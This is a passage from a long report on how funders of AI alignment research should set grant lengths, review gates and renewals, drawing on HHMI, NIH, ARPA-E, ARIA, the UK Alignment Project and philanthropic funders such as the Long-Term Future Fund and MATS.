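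### Other explanations for the HHMI results

HHMI might choose better scientists, which would explain the extra hits but not the extra failures, since better scientists should presumably fail less often. But the judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new, and Azoulay and colleagues admit they can't rule this out.

HHMI's generous research budgets are a more serious problem for the comparison. Its scientists did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded ones. A laboratory with more money can try more ideas, and so produce more hits and more failures, even if nobody in it becomes bolder. The comparison also can't separate the effect of longer funding from the effects of HHMI's expert feedback and the freedom to change projects.

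HHMI ended the appointments of 15.5% of the scientists at the first review and 28.3% of the remainder at the second, so about four in ten had lost their appointment after two terms. The scientists' output had little effect on the first decision but a clear effect on the second. HHMI's record therefore supports holding the serious review later, but it provides little evidence of what would happen without one.

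Everyone in the comparison had an outstanding record and several years' experience running a laboratory. Many applicants for a first alignment grant have neither, so a funder has less reason to trust that they will use five years well.

### Newer evidence from grants

Longer grants alone may do less than the HHMI results suggest. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked American professors how they would respond to hypothetical grants of random size and length. Longer grants made professors less focused on speed, but only tenured professors became more willing to take risks. Making a grant 15–30% larger or longer changed the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The average professor would give up about $50,000 of funding for an extra year.

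Few independent alignment researchers have anything like tenure, so an extra year may not make them much bolder if they expect to be unemployed afterwards. But Myers and Tham found that researchers who could easily get money elsewhere cared less about time, so people with only one likely funder might value the extra year more than these professors did. The professors' answers are also predictions about hypothetical grants, and doubling an 18-month grant is a much larger change than 30%.

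The evidence is stronger that renewal decisions work against risky research. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined 103,164 NIH grant cycles between 1980 and 2015. It measured risk in four ways, including whether a grant's papers had extreme results and whether the investigator had moved away from earlier work. On every measure, the NIH's renewal rate was 4 to 11 percentage points lower for the riskiest tenth of grants than for the safest tenth. The penalty was larger in more novel areas and for inexperienced investigators, which describes much of alignment research.

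Some of this penalty may be reasonable. The measures rely on how the first grant turned out, and a funder should be less willing to renew after a failure that counts against the agenda. But among the grants the NIH renewed, patents cited papers from the riskier ones more often. Azoulay and Greenblatt take this as a sign that the penalty may be too large.

### How long a first alignment grant should be

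In the running example, the first gate is worth little. Suppose r is 0.25 and the funder promises three years at the start instead of 18 months. Without the promise, the funder would end the grant at month 18 only if the researchers had neither a breakthrough nor a proof of the lemma. This happens about 61% of the time, and continuing then loses about £20,000, so the promise costs about £12,500 on average, assuming that any money left after an early breakthrough pays for useful follow-up work.

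The promise is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a breakthrough within three years from 10.6% to 10.7%, so even the small effects that professors predicted could be enough to justify it. The case is weaker if r is 1, because the promise then costs about £35,000.

If a two-month test can show that the researchers' definition fits no real network, the funder won't want to be committed to paying for 34 more months of the same agenda. It could follow HHMI and guarantee the researchers' funding while letting them change the question. But if the team is new, the funder may not yet trust its choice of question, and a short grant for the test would be a better start.

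For a slow agenda with no such test, two to three years is a reasonable first grant, with an advisory review about halfway. According to *In Research, Time is as Important as Money*, the HHMI study influenced the NIH to offer several longer awards, including an eight-year one that continues only after a favorable review at five years. ARPA-E manages its projects much more closely, setting specific technical milestones for each, as Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) describe in *Funding Breakthrough Research*. Close management makes more sense when engineers can say in advance what a working device must do.

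The case for long grants gets weaker as advanced AI gets closer. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that it becomes too late for an alignment result to matter. A result that takes 18 months then has a 72% chance of arriving in time, while one that takes five years has a 33% chance. The slower result would have to be more than twice as valuable to be worth the wait.

Fast progress also makes it more likely that an agenda will become obsolete during the grant, as happened to part of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. The grant can include a clause that lets the funder end or redirect it if specified outside events make the work unnecessary. Since the clause doesn't depend on the researchers' own results, it gives them little reason to avoid risky work.

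Better AI tools may also let researchers explore faster. In Manso's model, the researcher needs enough time to fail once and then try something else. If AI shortens that time from three years to one, a one-year grant can offer the same protection against early failure. A funder could ask applicants how long two serious attempts would take, and use the answer to set the length of the first grant.

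## What research agencies with formal gates do

ARPA-E, the American energy research agency, reviews its projects every three months, whereas HHMI gives its scientists years before the first serious review. ARPA-E has operated since 2009 and takes its methods from DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. Title 42 of the U.S. Code requires ARPA-E's director to assess programmes through technical milestones and terminate those that are not achieving their goals. Programme directors are responsible for recommending when to restructure or end a project. The director of ARPA-H, a similar agency for health research, has much the same duties under the U.S. Code.

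Although ARPA-E has these powers, it has ended few projects and changed a great many.

### Quarterly ratings

Before an ARPA-E project starts, the team and the programme director agree on a budget, a timeline and a set of technical milestones. In the agency's early years, the average award was $2.3 million, and projects were planned to last from six months to four years. The team reports to the programme director every quarter, whereas the NIH asks for a progress report once a year.

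After each report, the programme director rates the project's technical progress, cost, schedule and overall performance as green, yellow or red. Green means the project is on track. Yellow means it has missed milestones but can recover. Red means it has missed a major "go/no-go" milestone and may not recover.

The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) analysed these ratings for the agency's first six years. Overall, programme directors rated 55% of quarters green, 38% yellow and 7% red. The ratings tended to persist:

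| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

If a project's next rating depended only on its current one, 28% of red projects would be green a year later, and 26% would still be red. These figures are probably too optimistic. Each row adds up to 100%, so the table leaves out projects that ended before their next rating. A project that has been red for a year may also have more serious problems than one that has just missed its first major milestone. The programme director can also change the milestones, so some projects may have turned green because their targets got easier.

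About three-quarters of the ratings were the same as the previous one. A conceptual agenda usually progresses more slowly than a battery project, so quarterly ratings of it would probably change even less often. An alignment funder might do better to talk to the researchers every quarter and rate the agenda once or twice a year.

### Few terminations and many changes

ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%. The real share may be higher, because the National Academies elsewhere report that only 234 of the 471 projects begun were complete by the end of 2015. If all 25 were among those 234, the share was about 11%.

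Both figures are lower than the 15.5% of scientists whom HHMI dropped at its lenient first review. The comparison is loose because ARPA-E projects end after about three years anyway, so the agency can stop funding a project without terminating it.

All but three of the terminated projects ended on a red rating, but most projects that turned red survived. About 39% of projects had at least one red quarter, and some had several in a row before recovering. ARPA-E has no set number of red quarters after which it ends a project. The National Academies think this discretion can be useful, for example when a lead researcher's illness delays the work for a few months.

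A missed milestone usually leads to a conversation about what the team has learned. If the target was too ambitious, the programme director may lower, postpone or drop it. The director may also make later milestones harder if the team met the earlier ones easily. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and for 17% of projects this happened in at least 25% of the quarters measured. The share of projects whose milestones changed is probably higher, because the agency's database didn't separately record changes to a milestone's target or date. On average, projects also gained $0.2 million in funding and half a year.

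ARPA-E uses milestones mainly as prompts for renegotiation. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, describe the agency's choices as options to abandon, shrink or expand a project. Using internal data, they found that staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and did so more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. This makes sense if projects that are going well already have the money they need. The finding also suggests that the reviews did more to limit losses than to move money to the best projects, although Azoulay and colleagues note that well-rated projects were likely to get larger budgets.

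Goldstein and Kearney also compared projects that had lost time or money with projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. The cut projects were less likely to produce short-term research outputs. This could mean that programme directors were good at spotting weak projects. But a team that planned for three years and got two may have less to show than one that planned for two from the start, even if its idea was just as good.

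Renegotiation is useful only if the funder remembers the missed milestone that led to it. Suppose the two researchers in the running example miss their lemma, and the funder replaces it with an easier one that researchers would prove in 90% of workable agendas and 80% of the others. They prove it. Together, the two results lower the probability that the agenda is workable from 20% to about 14%. If the file records only that the researchers met their milestone, a new grantmaker who takes this to mean the original lemma will raise the estimate to 33%.

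The funder should therefore keep a record of the original milestone, its result and the reason for the change. ARPA-E didn't systematically record its reasons for changing milestones, and the National Academies say it would need to before anyone could tell whether the changes affected the ratings. An alignment funder with a few dozen grants could record each reason in a sentence or two.

### What ARPA-E's record can't show

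Nobody has compared ARPA-E projects with similar projects that had the same money but no gates, and the National Academies point out that control groups are difficult to create for government programmes. There is some evidence that the awards help. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, Goldstein reports that start-ups patented at twice the rate of other groups after winning one. But the winners got money, advice and prestige as well as milestones, so the result doesn't show whether the gates contributed.

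The gates may matter most before a project begins, because a funder can take more risks in choosing projects if it can stop the bad ones early. If ARPA-E had ranked applications only by their reviewers' scores, it would not have chosen about half of its projects. Among applications with the same average score, programme directors were more likely to pick those on which the reviewers disagreed. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that this discretion and early termination work best together. The National Academies found no sign that the lower-scoring projects did worse, but too few had finished for a proper test.

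DARPA's history doesn't settle the matter either. According to Azoulay and colleagues, its directors emphasised milestones and go/no-go reviews from 1975 to 1977 and again from 2001 to 2008, while in the 1960s and 1990s the agency was known for betting on the right people. ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, came out of the 1960s, so strict gates evidently weren't necessary for a breakthrough. In the later strict period, the share of DARPA's money going to academic researchers fell by half. That might mean gates harm early-stage research, but the agency was also turning towards applied military work at the time.

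A more basic difficulty is that ARPA-E sets engineering targets. Its 2010 programme on energy storage, for example, considered only ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Azoulay and colleagues argue that this approach needs a mission with measurable goals and sub-goals. They doubt that it would suit efforts to understand the human brain, because nobody can measure how much of the brain scientists understand. Nobody can measure progress towards a theory of agents either. The approach fits an alignment project better when there is something to measure, such as how often a monitor catches a model trying to deceive it.

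Active management also takes a lot of staff. In 2017 ARPA-E had about 15 programme directors for a budget of roughly $280 million a year, plus contractors for technical support. At that ratio, a funder making $1 billion in grants a year would need more than 50 directors. An ARPA-E (2024) fact sheet still describes the same system of fixed funding periods, set milestones and active management, so the agency evidently considers it worth the effort. If an alignment funder is already slow to process renewals, reviewing every grant quarterly would probably make the delays worse.

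### ARIA's cancelled award

ARPA-E's reviews mostly assess whether a team is on track. But ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in its Safeguarded AI programme before choosing a team, because of progress elsewhere.

The £59 million programme began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. Its original plan was to contain powerful AI in a secure facility and use it to produce narrower AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, for tasks such as running critical infrastructure. One strand would develop the mathematical language and tools, another the machine learning, and a third the applications.

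The cancelled award would have funded the machine-learning strand throughout 2026 and 2027. ARIA's June 2025 call for proposals was also open to teams that had not taken part in the preliminary phase.

The winner would have reported against a series of technical milestones, with light quarterly reports on progress and costs. Applicants would draft the milestones, and ARIA would refine them with the winner at the start of the project. This is a reasonable compromise between letting researchers choose milestones that suit them and imposing targets from outside. ARIA also encouraged applicants to list many research directions, on the understanding that they would drop most of them as they learned what worked.

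The call's most useful questions were about measurement. Applicants had to propose metrics for each of four technical objectives and establish how well off-the-shelf tools already performed on them. They then had to predict how those scores would change over two years, given both their own work and general improvements in AI. The answers would have given ARIA an estimate of what its £18 million would add to the progress that would have happened anyway.

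ARIA reached its own view on this before making an award. In ARIA's account, published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple says every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also exceeded expectations. Dalrymple was responding to a trend across the last four or five models.

By then Dalrymple thought ARIA would more likely than not select nobody, but had not realised that it could abandon the selection so close to the 1 October application deadline. The option came up only when Dalrymple mentioned the likely outcome to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed.

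Stopping then caused little disruption because no researchers lost an existing grant. It may have been harder on applicants, since a full application ran to 30–50 pages and required at least £3.6 million in conditional funding from elsewhere. The case shows that a funder can act quickly between phases. It is weaker evidence that ARIA would have ended the award a year later, when a new organisation and its staff would have depended on the money.

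### Where the money went

The £18 million went to the mathematical tools. Another reason for the wider change of plan, according to ARIA's revised programme thesis of May 2026, was that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeeper" systems had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is building open-source tools that would let large numbers of AI agents write software along with proofs that it is correct.

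ARIA's forecast about AI looks right so far. The revised thesis cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line piece of scientific software without help, which would have taken an engineer two to 17 weeks. A few months later, Claude finished formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Neither result shows that commercial models can do everything the cancelled team would have worked on, but both required skills close to those the programme needs.

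It's too early to tell whether the redirected money is doing more good. As of September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 11 theory projects as active and seven as closed. One of the closed projects is Vanessa Kosoy's work on a learning-theoretic approach to AI safety, a conceptual alignment agenda. ARIA doesn't explain why any of the seven closed, and some may simply have finished.

The new cybersecurity projects should produce clearer evidence. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will try to break each system the teams verify. As of December 2026, ARIA had not announced the winners of the first call. It was accepting further applications in quarterly batches and reserved the right to fund none of them in a given round.

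The cancellation rested on a prediction that AI companies would soon develop the missing capabilities anyway, so it is easier to check than most decisions to stop funding research. If the companies still haven't developed them by the end of 2027, ARIA was probably wrong to cancel.

### Asking whether the world has changed

ARIA could not have learned what it needed to know from any milestone set for the machine-learning team, because the team might have met every target and still produced something that was about to become available anyway. A gate should therefore also assess developments outside the grant, which can matter more than the researchers' results.

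Suppose the two researchers reach their first gate with r at 0.25 and no breakthrough. Another 18 months of work is worth about £459,000 and costs £300,000, but funding it adds nothing if someone else would produce the same result in time to be useful. If the chance of that is more than about 35%, the funder should end the grant. If the researchers have proved their lemma, the next 18 months is worth about £800,000, and the cutoff rises to about 63%. If the chance is 75%, the funder should end the grant whether or not they have proved it.

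The same outside change can also make a grant more valuable. If better AI tools raise r to 1 from this gate on, the next 18 months without the lemma are worth about £1.14 million. Even with a 75% chance that someone else achieves the same result, they are worth £285,000, almost enough to justify renewal. ARIA saw both effects in one programme, where faster AI progress made a dedicated machine-learning team less useful but made mathematical tools more useful because AI agents would be able to work with them. A funder therefore has to review its grants one at a time when AI progresses faster than expected.

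For some projects, the check can be almost mechanical. The funder can use ARIA's idea of a baseline by measuring what off-the-shelf models can do when the grant begins and repeating the test at every gate. If a commercial model reaches the grant's target by itself, the funder has little reason to keep paying for work on that target.

A conceptual agenda seldom has a target like this, but it depends on assumptions. The theory of agents assumes that developers will keep building AI systems that resemble its agents, that nobody else is about to solve the problem, and that someone will be able to use the answer. The researchers and the funder could write these assumptions down at the start and decide what would count against each one. ARIA's revised thesis partly does this by listing open questions that the programme expects to revisit, including whether frontier models will remain reasonably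 steerable through 2030.

Funders also change their plans for reasons unrelated to the research. The Clean Air Task Force's *Continued uncertainty* (2026) counts 648 US Energy Department awards on two lists marked for cancellation in October 2025. In April 2026 the department circulated a list of awards to retain or modify, including some originally made by ARPA-E, but it covered only 284 of the 648. Such a decision doesn't show whether a project was working. A funder that ends an alignment grant because its own budget or priorities have changed should say so publicly, or other funders may take the decision as evidence against the research agenda.

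## How alignment grantmakers renew grants

ARPA-E and ARIA planned their reviews as part of each programme. Most alignment funders instead make fixed-term grants, and researchers who want to continue have to apply again. The clearest exception is the UK's Alignment Project, where government grants come with a contract that lets officials change or stop the funding every month.

### The Alignment Project's monthly reviews

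The Alignment Project's funders awarded about £27 million to the first 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, so about six in ten succeeded. AISI's *How to apply* gives a default project length of one year. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended only four to six months for projects the institute funded directly.

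Some of the money comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose standard agreement applicants usually can't negotiate. Other funders in the coalition can set their own terms. The DSIT agreement lists milestones, with a measure and a schedule of checks for each, and recipients report on them every month. After each review, DSIT can continue the grant as planned, increase or reduce it, change the milestones, ask for improvements, recover unspent money or end the grant.

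A month is too short to learn much about a conceptual agenda. In the earlier example where workable agendas reach a milestone twice as fast as others, a month without the milestone lowers the probability that the agenda is workable only from 20% to 19.6%. Monthly contact can still show whether a team has stopped working or needs help. AISI expects this contact to include calls with a "research sponsor", an AISI researcher who advises the project.

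DSIT can also declare a default if it thinks a team isn't making satisfactory progress. It can then suspend payments, end the grant or demand back some or all of the money it has paid, though it must first give the team a chance to fix any problem it considers fixable.

This is a strong threat to attach to exploratory research. A team trying to prove a theorem could miss its milestone by finding a counterexample, which might be the most useful thing it could have learned. DSIT and the researchers could avoid this by agreeing at the start that a completed test counts as progress whatever its result. AISI also says it might not ask for a partial refund if a team has valid reasons for leaving a project unfinished. All this guidance predates the first grants, so it can't show how often officials use their powers.

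DSIT's grant agreement gives researchers less freedom than HHMI gives its scientists. Grantees can't change the funded work on their own, and the agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. Either side can end it on 30 working days' notice without giving a reason. DSIT can ask for a plan to wind down or transfer the work, but it won't pay the costs of ending anyone's employment.

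At AISI, sponsors help applicants improve their proposals but can't sit on the panel that assesses them. This is a good way to keep a sponsor's enthusiasm from deciding who gets funded, but the agreement has no similar rule for the monthly reviews.

A team that needs more money can submit a rationale, a budget and an impact assessment, but AISI doesn't guarantee extra funding. At the end of the project, the team submits a final report, which staff compare with the agreed outcomes, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The guidance doesn't link that report to a decision about renewal. The team could instead apply in a later round, but AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. A team on a six-month grant could therefore pass every monthly review and still have no round to apply to when its money ran out.

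### Reapplying to a philanthropic funder

Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical safety research has no separate procedure for renewals and no rules about milestones. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest. If staff wanted to know more, applicants then sent a research plan, a timeline, a budget and details of their organisation. For a small grant, a short video meeting after that was likely to be enough. For a larger one, staff wanted to discuss their biggest concerns.

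Coefficient Giving's staff make forecasts about their grants, which serve as a kind of private milestone. If grantees don't see these forecasts, they can't game them, but they also can't tell what the funder expects. The funder was more open with its first grant to MIRI, when it published its conditions.

The Long-Term Future Fund's grants to alignment researcher Alexander Turner show how renewal can work without formal milestones. The fund gave Turner about $30,000 a year from 2020 to 2022, and in 2023 it approved $220,000 for a full year's work. Over that time, his research questions changed from why AI systems might seek power to how training shapes a model's values.

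The fund manager who evaluated these grants disagreed strongly with Turner's choice of research directions, but kept recommending support because the work was high quality and produced more insight than the manager had expected. These recommendations are better evidence than praise from someone who liked the direction from the start, but they are mainly evidence about Turner. The manager could reasonably have renewed the grant while still doubting each agenda.

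The fund also renewed its support for Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical approach to AI safety that ARIA has also funded. After making a similar grant in late 2020, it agreed to pay $100,000 to cover half of Kosoy's stipend for two years. The fund manager had read little of the central technical work and had found nobody who could explain it simply. The decision relied mostly on positive references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions. As with MIRI, the fund needed other people's judgement because the work was hard to check.

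Renewal is easier when a trial grant produces something people can see. Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund also set up ARM Fund, a sister fund for AI safety. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes an early grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI risk. Other funders were sceptical of the format, so the grant was partly meant to test whether it worked. The videos reached hundreds of thousands of people, and the managers kept funding them. Theoretical work, such as a definition of an agent, has no audience figures, so a trial grant for it needs a test chosen in advance.

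### One enthusiast or an average

Funders also differ in how much support a project needs from the people who assess it. At the ARM Fund, one manager investigates an application, writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5. Other managers read the assessment and add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3.

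Suppose four managers score a conceptual agenda +5, +1, +1 and +1. The average is 2, so the fund rejects it, even though one manager thinks the grant is excellent and none thinks it is a bad idea.

The same agenda might do well at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose process favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about. Each recommender estimates the value of giving each applicant more money (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Software then goes through the recommenders in turn, allocating money to what each values most. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates. The funders decide how far to trust each recommender and can adjust the final amounts.

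This should help unusual agendas, on which experts often disagree. It also makes the fund more likely to support a bad agenda because one recommender happens to like it. As in the earlier example of ten reviewers, a funder would learn little from knowing only that one recommender out of a dozen was impressed. In practice, the recommenders discuss their views, and an agenda with several supporters can get more money, so a funder can learn more from the final amount.

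Most grants to organisations in the fund's 2023 round were for general support, which lets the recipient decide how to spend the money. A team can therefore change its research question without asking permission, and when it next applies, the fund judges the whole organisation.

Lightspeed Grants, a related programme that also got most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, split many of its awards into two tranches. One project on the foundations of agency received $85,400 of its $100,400 in the first tranche. The fund's announcement gives no condition for the second, so the split may only reflect when the money became available, rather than a plan to review progress before paying the rest.

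Manifund, a funding platform, gives budgets to individual experts called regrantors, who can make grants without a panel's agreement. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 of their grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 per grant. Regrantors often publish their reasons, and some fund the same project several times. For example, Joel Becker gave AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of AI, $20,000 in July 2025, $20,000 in October and $32,000 in December.

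Small, frequent payments work well when a project regularly releases things people can use. They suit conceptual work less well, though regrantors support some of it. In June 2025 Thomas Larsen gave $30,000 to a project on acausal interactions, in which agents coordinate without being able to communicate or affect one another. Larsen had asked several trusted people about the team and heard only good things. The project received another $10,000 in January 2026.

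Repeated support of this kind is uncommon. The 146 grants that regrantors made from April 2025 to June 2026 include only four cases of the same regrantor funding the same project in more than one month. This count misses teams that returned with a new project page, and it can't show how many teams asked for more money and didn't get it.

### How often funders refuse renewals

None of these funders gives a refusal rate for renewals in its guidance or grant lists. Such a rate would help applicants plan, but it would be a poor measure of how strict a funder is, since many teams with disappointing results probably never apply for renewal.

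Funders also turn down good projects when they have less money. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard at the end of 2022, when less funding was available for work on the long-term future. Under the new standard, it would have turned down 28% of the grants it made earlier that year. In 2023 it put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants that met the higher standard.

A researcher whose work was equally good in both years might therefore have received a first grant but been refused a renewal. A funder that refuses a renewal should record whether the reason was new evidence about the agenda, doubts about the team or a shortage of money.

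### The MATS extension

MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, starts with a research project of about 12 weeks. Fellows who "demonstrate strong research potential" can then apply for 6 to 12 months of further funding, according to MATS's *Winter 2026*. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* describes the extension for the following winter as open to "select fellows".

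About 75% of MATS fellows continue, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. Admission is more selective. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that MATS accepted only 4.3% of first-stage applicants in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. At those rates, 1,000 first-stage applicants would yield 43 fellows, about 32 of whom would continue.

MATS fellows complete two milestones in the first 12 weeks. The first was a project proposal or research plan in earlier rounds, and the second is a poster at a symposium attended by people who work in AI safety, according to *Applying to MATS*. The Longterm Wiki adds that in their summer 2023 plans, fellows had to name the danger their research addressed, explain how the work would help, and set specific, measurable goals with deadlines. These requirements don't show how much each part counted towards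 an extension.

The plan and the poster can show whether someone chooses sensible questions, responds to criticism and finishes projects. They are less useful for judging a conceptual agenda, which rarely succeeds or fails within 12 weeks. "Strong research potential" is also a judgement about the person, so another funder shouldn't treat an extension as evidence that the fellow's agenda works.

With a 75% continuation rate at MATS, an extension is fairly weak evidence even about the fellow's ability. Suppose half of the fellows will become strong researchers, and MATS extends 95% of that half and 55% of the rest. An extension would then raise the probability that a fellow is strong from 50% to 63%, and a refusal would lower it to 10%. That 10% is too low for a fellow who didn't continue for unknown reasons, because some fellows leave for a job or another grant.

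### Looking back at finished grants

A funder can improve its renewal decisions by checking how earlier ones turned out, but public reviews of alignment grants are rare. Nuño Sempere reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from 2018 and 2019, comparing each project's results with what one might have expected at the start. The review was quick and relied mostly on public information, which was too sparse to judge some projects.

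This is a quick way to find grants that clearly went well or badly. But the results depend on how much the reviewer expected, so a modest project can score better than an ambitious one that achieved more. It also puts conceptual work at a disadvantage, because a reviewer with little time can find a published paper much more easily than they can judge whether a definition was useful.

In 2023 the fund's managers had only rough internal measures of whether grants for learning new skills had worked, and they said they hoped to involve outside evaluators in a fuller review. One manager also admitted not reviewing the outcome of a workshop the fund had paid for.

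Another manager reassessed a $200,000 grant from early 2022 that had paid three people to build a prediction-market platform. The team had done as well as the manager expected or slightly better, but the manager had become less sure the grant was good value because money for such projects had since become much scarcer. The team's performance is a reason to trust the manager's judgement of teams, while the change in funding affects how much the next team should get.

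MATS has followed up its extensions more systematically. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 fellows in a four-month extension and uses surveys and interviews, some conducted about five months after the extension ended. It found that 75% had published results as a paper, a blog post or code.

A blog post is a low bar for renewing a grant, because someone can write one about nearly any four months of research, including work that should have stopped after the first month. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, but it accepts so few applicants that many of them might have done so without the program. A stronger test would compare fellows who only just received an extension with those who only just missed one.

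Coefficient Giving's scored forecasts remain the best public evidence on how well a large funder of alignment research predicts its grantees' results, though they also cover its other causes. The Alignment Project could eventually provide better evidence, because it will have agreed outcomes and a final report for each project. If AISI also asked an independent reviewer to reread the reports two or three years later, it could learn which early signs had been misleading.

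### Short grants and late decisions

The time it takes to get a decision can be a large part of a short grant. Apart from the Long-Term Future Fund's median, these are the times the funders planned for new applications:

| Funder | Length of projects | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 call | 6 months to 2 years | about 4 months, including 6 weeks to write the full proposal |
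| Alignment Project, first round | 6 months to 2 years, or 4 to 6 months if AISI funds them directly | 8 to 10 weeks after the deadline |
| Long-Term Future Fund, January 2022 to April 2023 | varied, with some grants for 4 months and others for 2 years | median of 29 days |

AISI's *Grants* sets out a timetable of up to ten weeks for the Challenge Fund, a smaller AISI programme that makes grants of up to £200,000.

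If a renewal took as long as a first application to Coefficient Giving, researchers on a six-month grant would have to apply after two months. The two researchers in the running example would have to apply in month 14 of 18, and the grantmaker would judge them on the evidence they had by then. A lemma they proved in month 16 would help only if the grantmaker was willing to consider late evidence. A funder should therefore set milestones for the date of the renewal application rather than the end of the grant.

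Short projects also make hiring difficult. AISI wanted work to start within about two weeks of a signed agreement, and one applicant objected that this left no time to recruit anyone. AISI replied that teams could include recruitment in their timetable or ask for a later start. This helps, but if hiring takes three months of a six-month project, the funder will see only three months of the new hire's work before it decides what to do next. AISI will pay PhD students for work on a project but doesn't intend to fund a full four-year PhD.

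Payment can be slow even after approval. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears. Under the DSIT agreement, a team claims each month's costs by the tenth working day of the next month, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim. The team might therefore not be reimbursed for January's salaries until the middle of March. The two researchers' work costs about £17,000 a month, so someone would have to cover roughly £40,000 in the meantime. A university can usually do that, but a new non-profit may not be able to. AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

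Independent researchers may have little money to live on if a renewal is late. The Long-Term Future Fund has often offered new grantees about 70% of what they could earn in industry, and self-employed people also have to pay for things like health insurance. Some applicants have waited much longer than the fund's median response time. One who applied at the end of April 2023 emailed the fund twice over the next four months without getting a reply, and a manager later apologised.

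Some teams look for emergency money elsewhere. In June 2025, Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, appealed for support on Manifund because its funding was about to end, and four regrantors gave it $115,000. In April 2026, Becker gave $150,000 in bridge funding to Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney. Teams like these have to fundraise when they should be finishing the work that a funder will judge.

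Funders mostly blame delays on a lack of staff. Coefficient Giving had a backlog of renewals for that reason, and it warned late applicants in its 2025 call that replies would be slow because staff had moved on to other stages of the process. At the Long-Term Future Fund, applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, or ten a month for each of its four permanent and five guest managers.

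Grantmakers are in short supply, and short grants make the shortage worse. A funder that supports a hundred agendas has to make 200 renewal decisions a year if its grants last six months, 67 if they last 18 months and 33 if they last three years. If each decision takes one person a week, renewals alone need more than four full-time grantmakers with six-month grants and less than one with three-year grants. Longer grants give the funder fewer chances to stop early, but for a slow agenda those chances are often worth little.

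A funder that expects to decide late can also extend a grant automatically until it decides. A two-month extension for the two researchers would cost about £33,000. At the first gate, with r at 0.25 and no breakthrough, their research in that time would be worth about £61,000, so the funder should be willing to pay for it anyway. Even if they had failed to prove their lemma, it would be worth about £37,000. For an agenda below the stopping threshold, the extension would lose money, but rarely more than it cost.

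Without the extension, the researchers may leave. Another 18 months of their work is worth about £159,000 more than it costs. If the delay makes them 20 percentage points more likely to take other jobs, the expected loss is about £32,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund can award a faster "speculation grant" before a funding round ends. If the amount recommended at the end of the round is larger, the applicant gets the difference. If it is smaller, the applicant keeps the speculation grant, so the fund sometimes pays more than its full review would support. In 2023, MATS received $885,000 in speculation grants, while recommendations from the slower processes totaled only about $346,000. For renewals, the fund could limit this excess by paying just enough early to keep a team together until the review is done.

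## Scaling a grant up and bringing one to an end

A funder renewing a grant judges whether another year or two of the same team's work is worth the cost. To scale the grant, the funder also has to estimate what each new person would add. A promising agenda may have only two people who understand it well enough to contribute, so evidence that justifies renewing a grant may not justify expanding it.

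### What another researcher would add

Each researcher in the running example costs £100,000 a year, so a third would cost £150,000 for the next 18 months. Suppose r is 0.25 for the original pair and rises in proportion to the amount of useful work. At the first gate, with no breakthrough, the funder's choices are worth:

| Evidence at the gate | Renewing the pair (cost £300,000) | Adding an equally productive third person (cost £150,000) | Adding someone half as productive (cost £150,000) |
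|---|---|---|---|
| They proved the lemma | £800,000 | £301,000 | £157,000 |
| No lemma was set as a milestone | £459,000 | £172,000 | £90,000 |
| They failed to prove it | £280,000 | £105,000 | £55,000 |

Without a proof of the lemma, the funder should renew the pair's grant but pay for a third researcher only if that person would be at least 86% as productive as one of the first two. Proving the lemma lowers this figure to about 48%.

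New people also take up other people's time. If the two original researchers each spend a day a week helping the newcomer, the team loses 40% of one person's work. Even a newcomer as good as they are then adds only 60% of one person's work, which justifies the hire only if the original researchers have proved the lemma.

A larger team needs an earlier gate, too. The funder in the example would stop paying two people about 2.7 years after the first gate if they still had no breakthrough. If the work divides perfectly, five people would do that much work in about 13 months, so an 18-month grant would run past the point where the funder should stop.

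For renewal, the funder needs to know what the results say about the agenda and whether the team is still the right one to pursue it. For scaling, it needs some further evidence:

- what the team's most recent hires have produced, as distinct from its founders
- which questions a newcomer could start on without daily help
- whether the team has suitable candidates
- what it would do with the money if it couldn't hire them.

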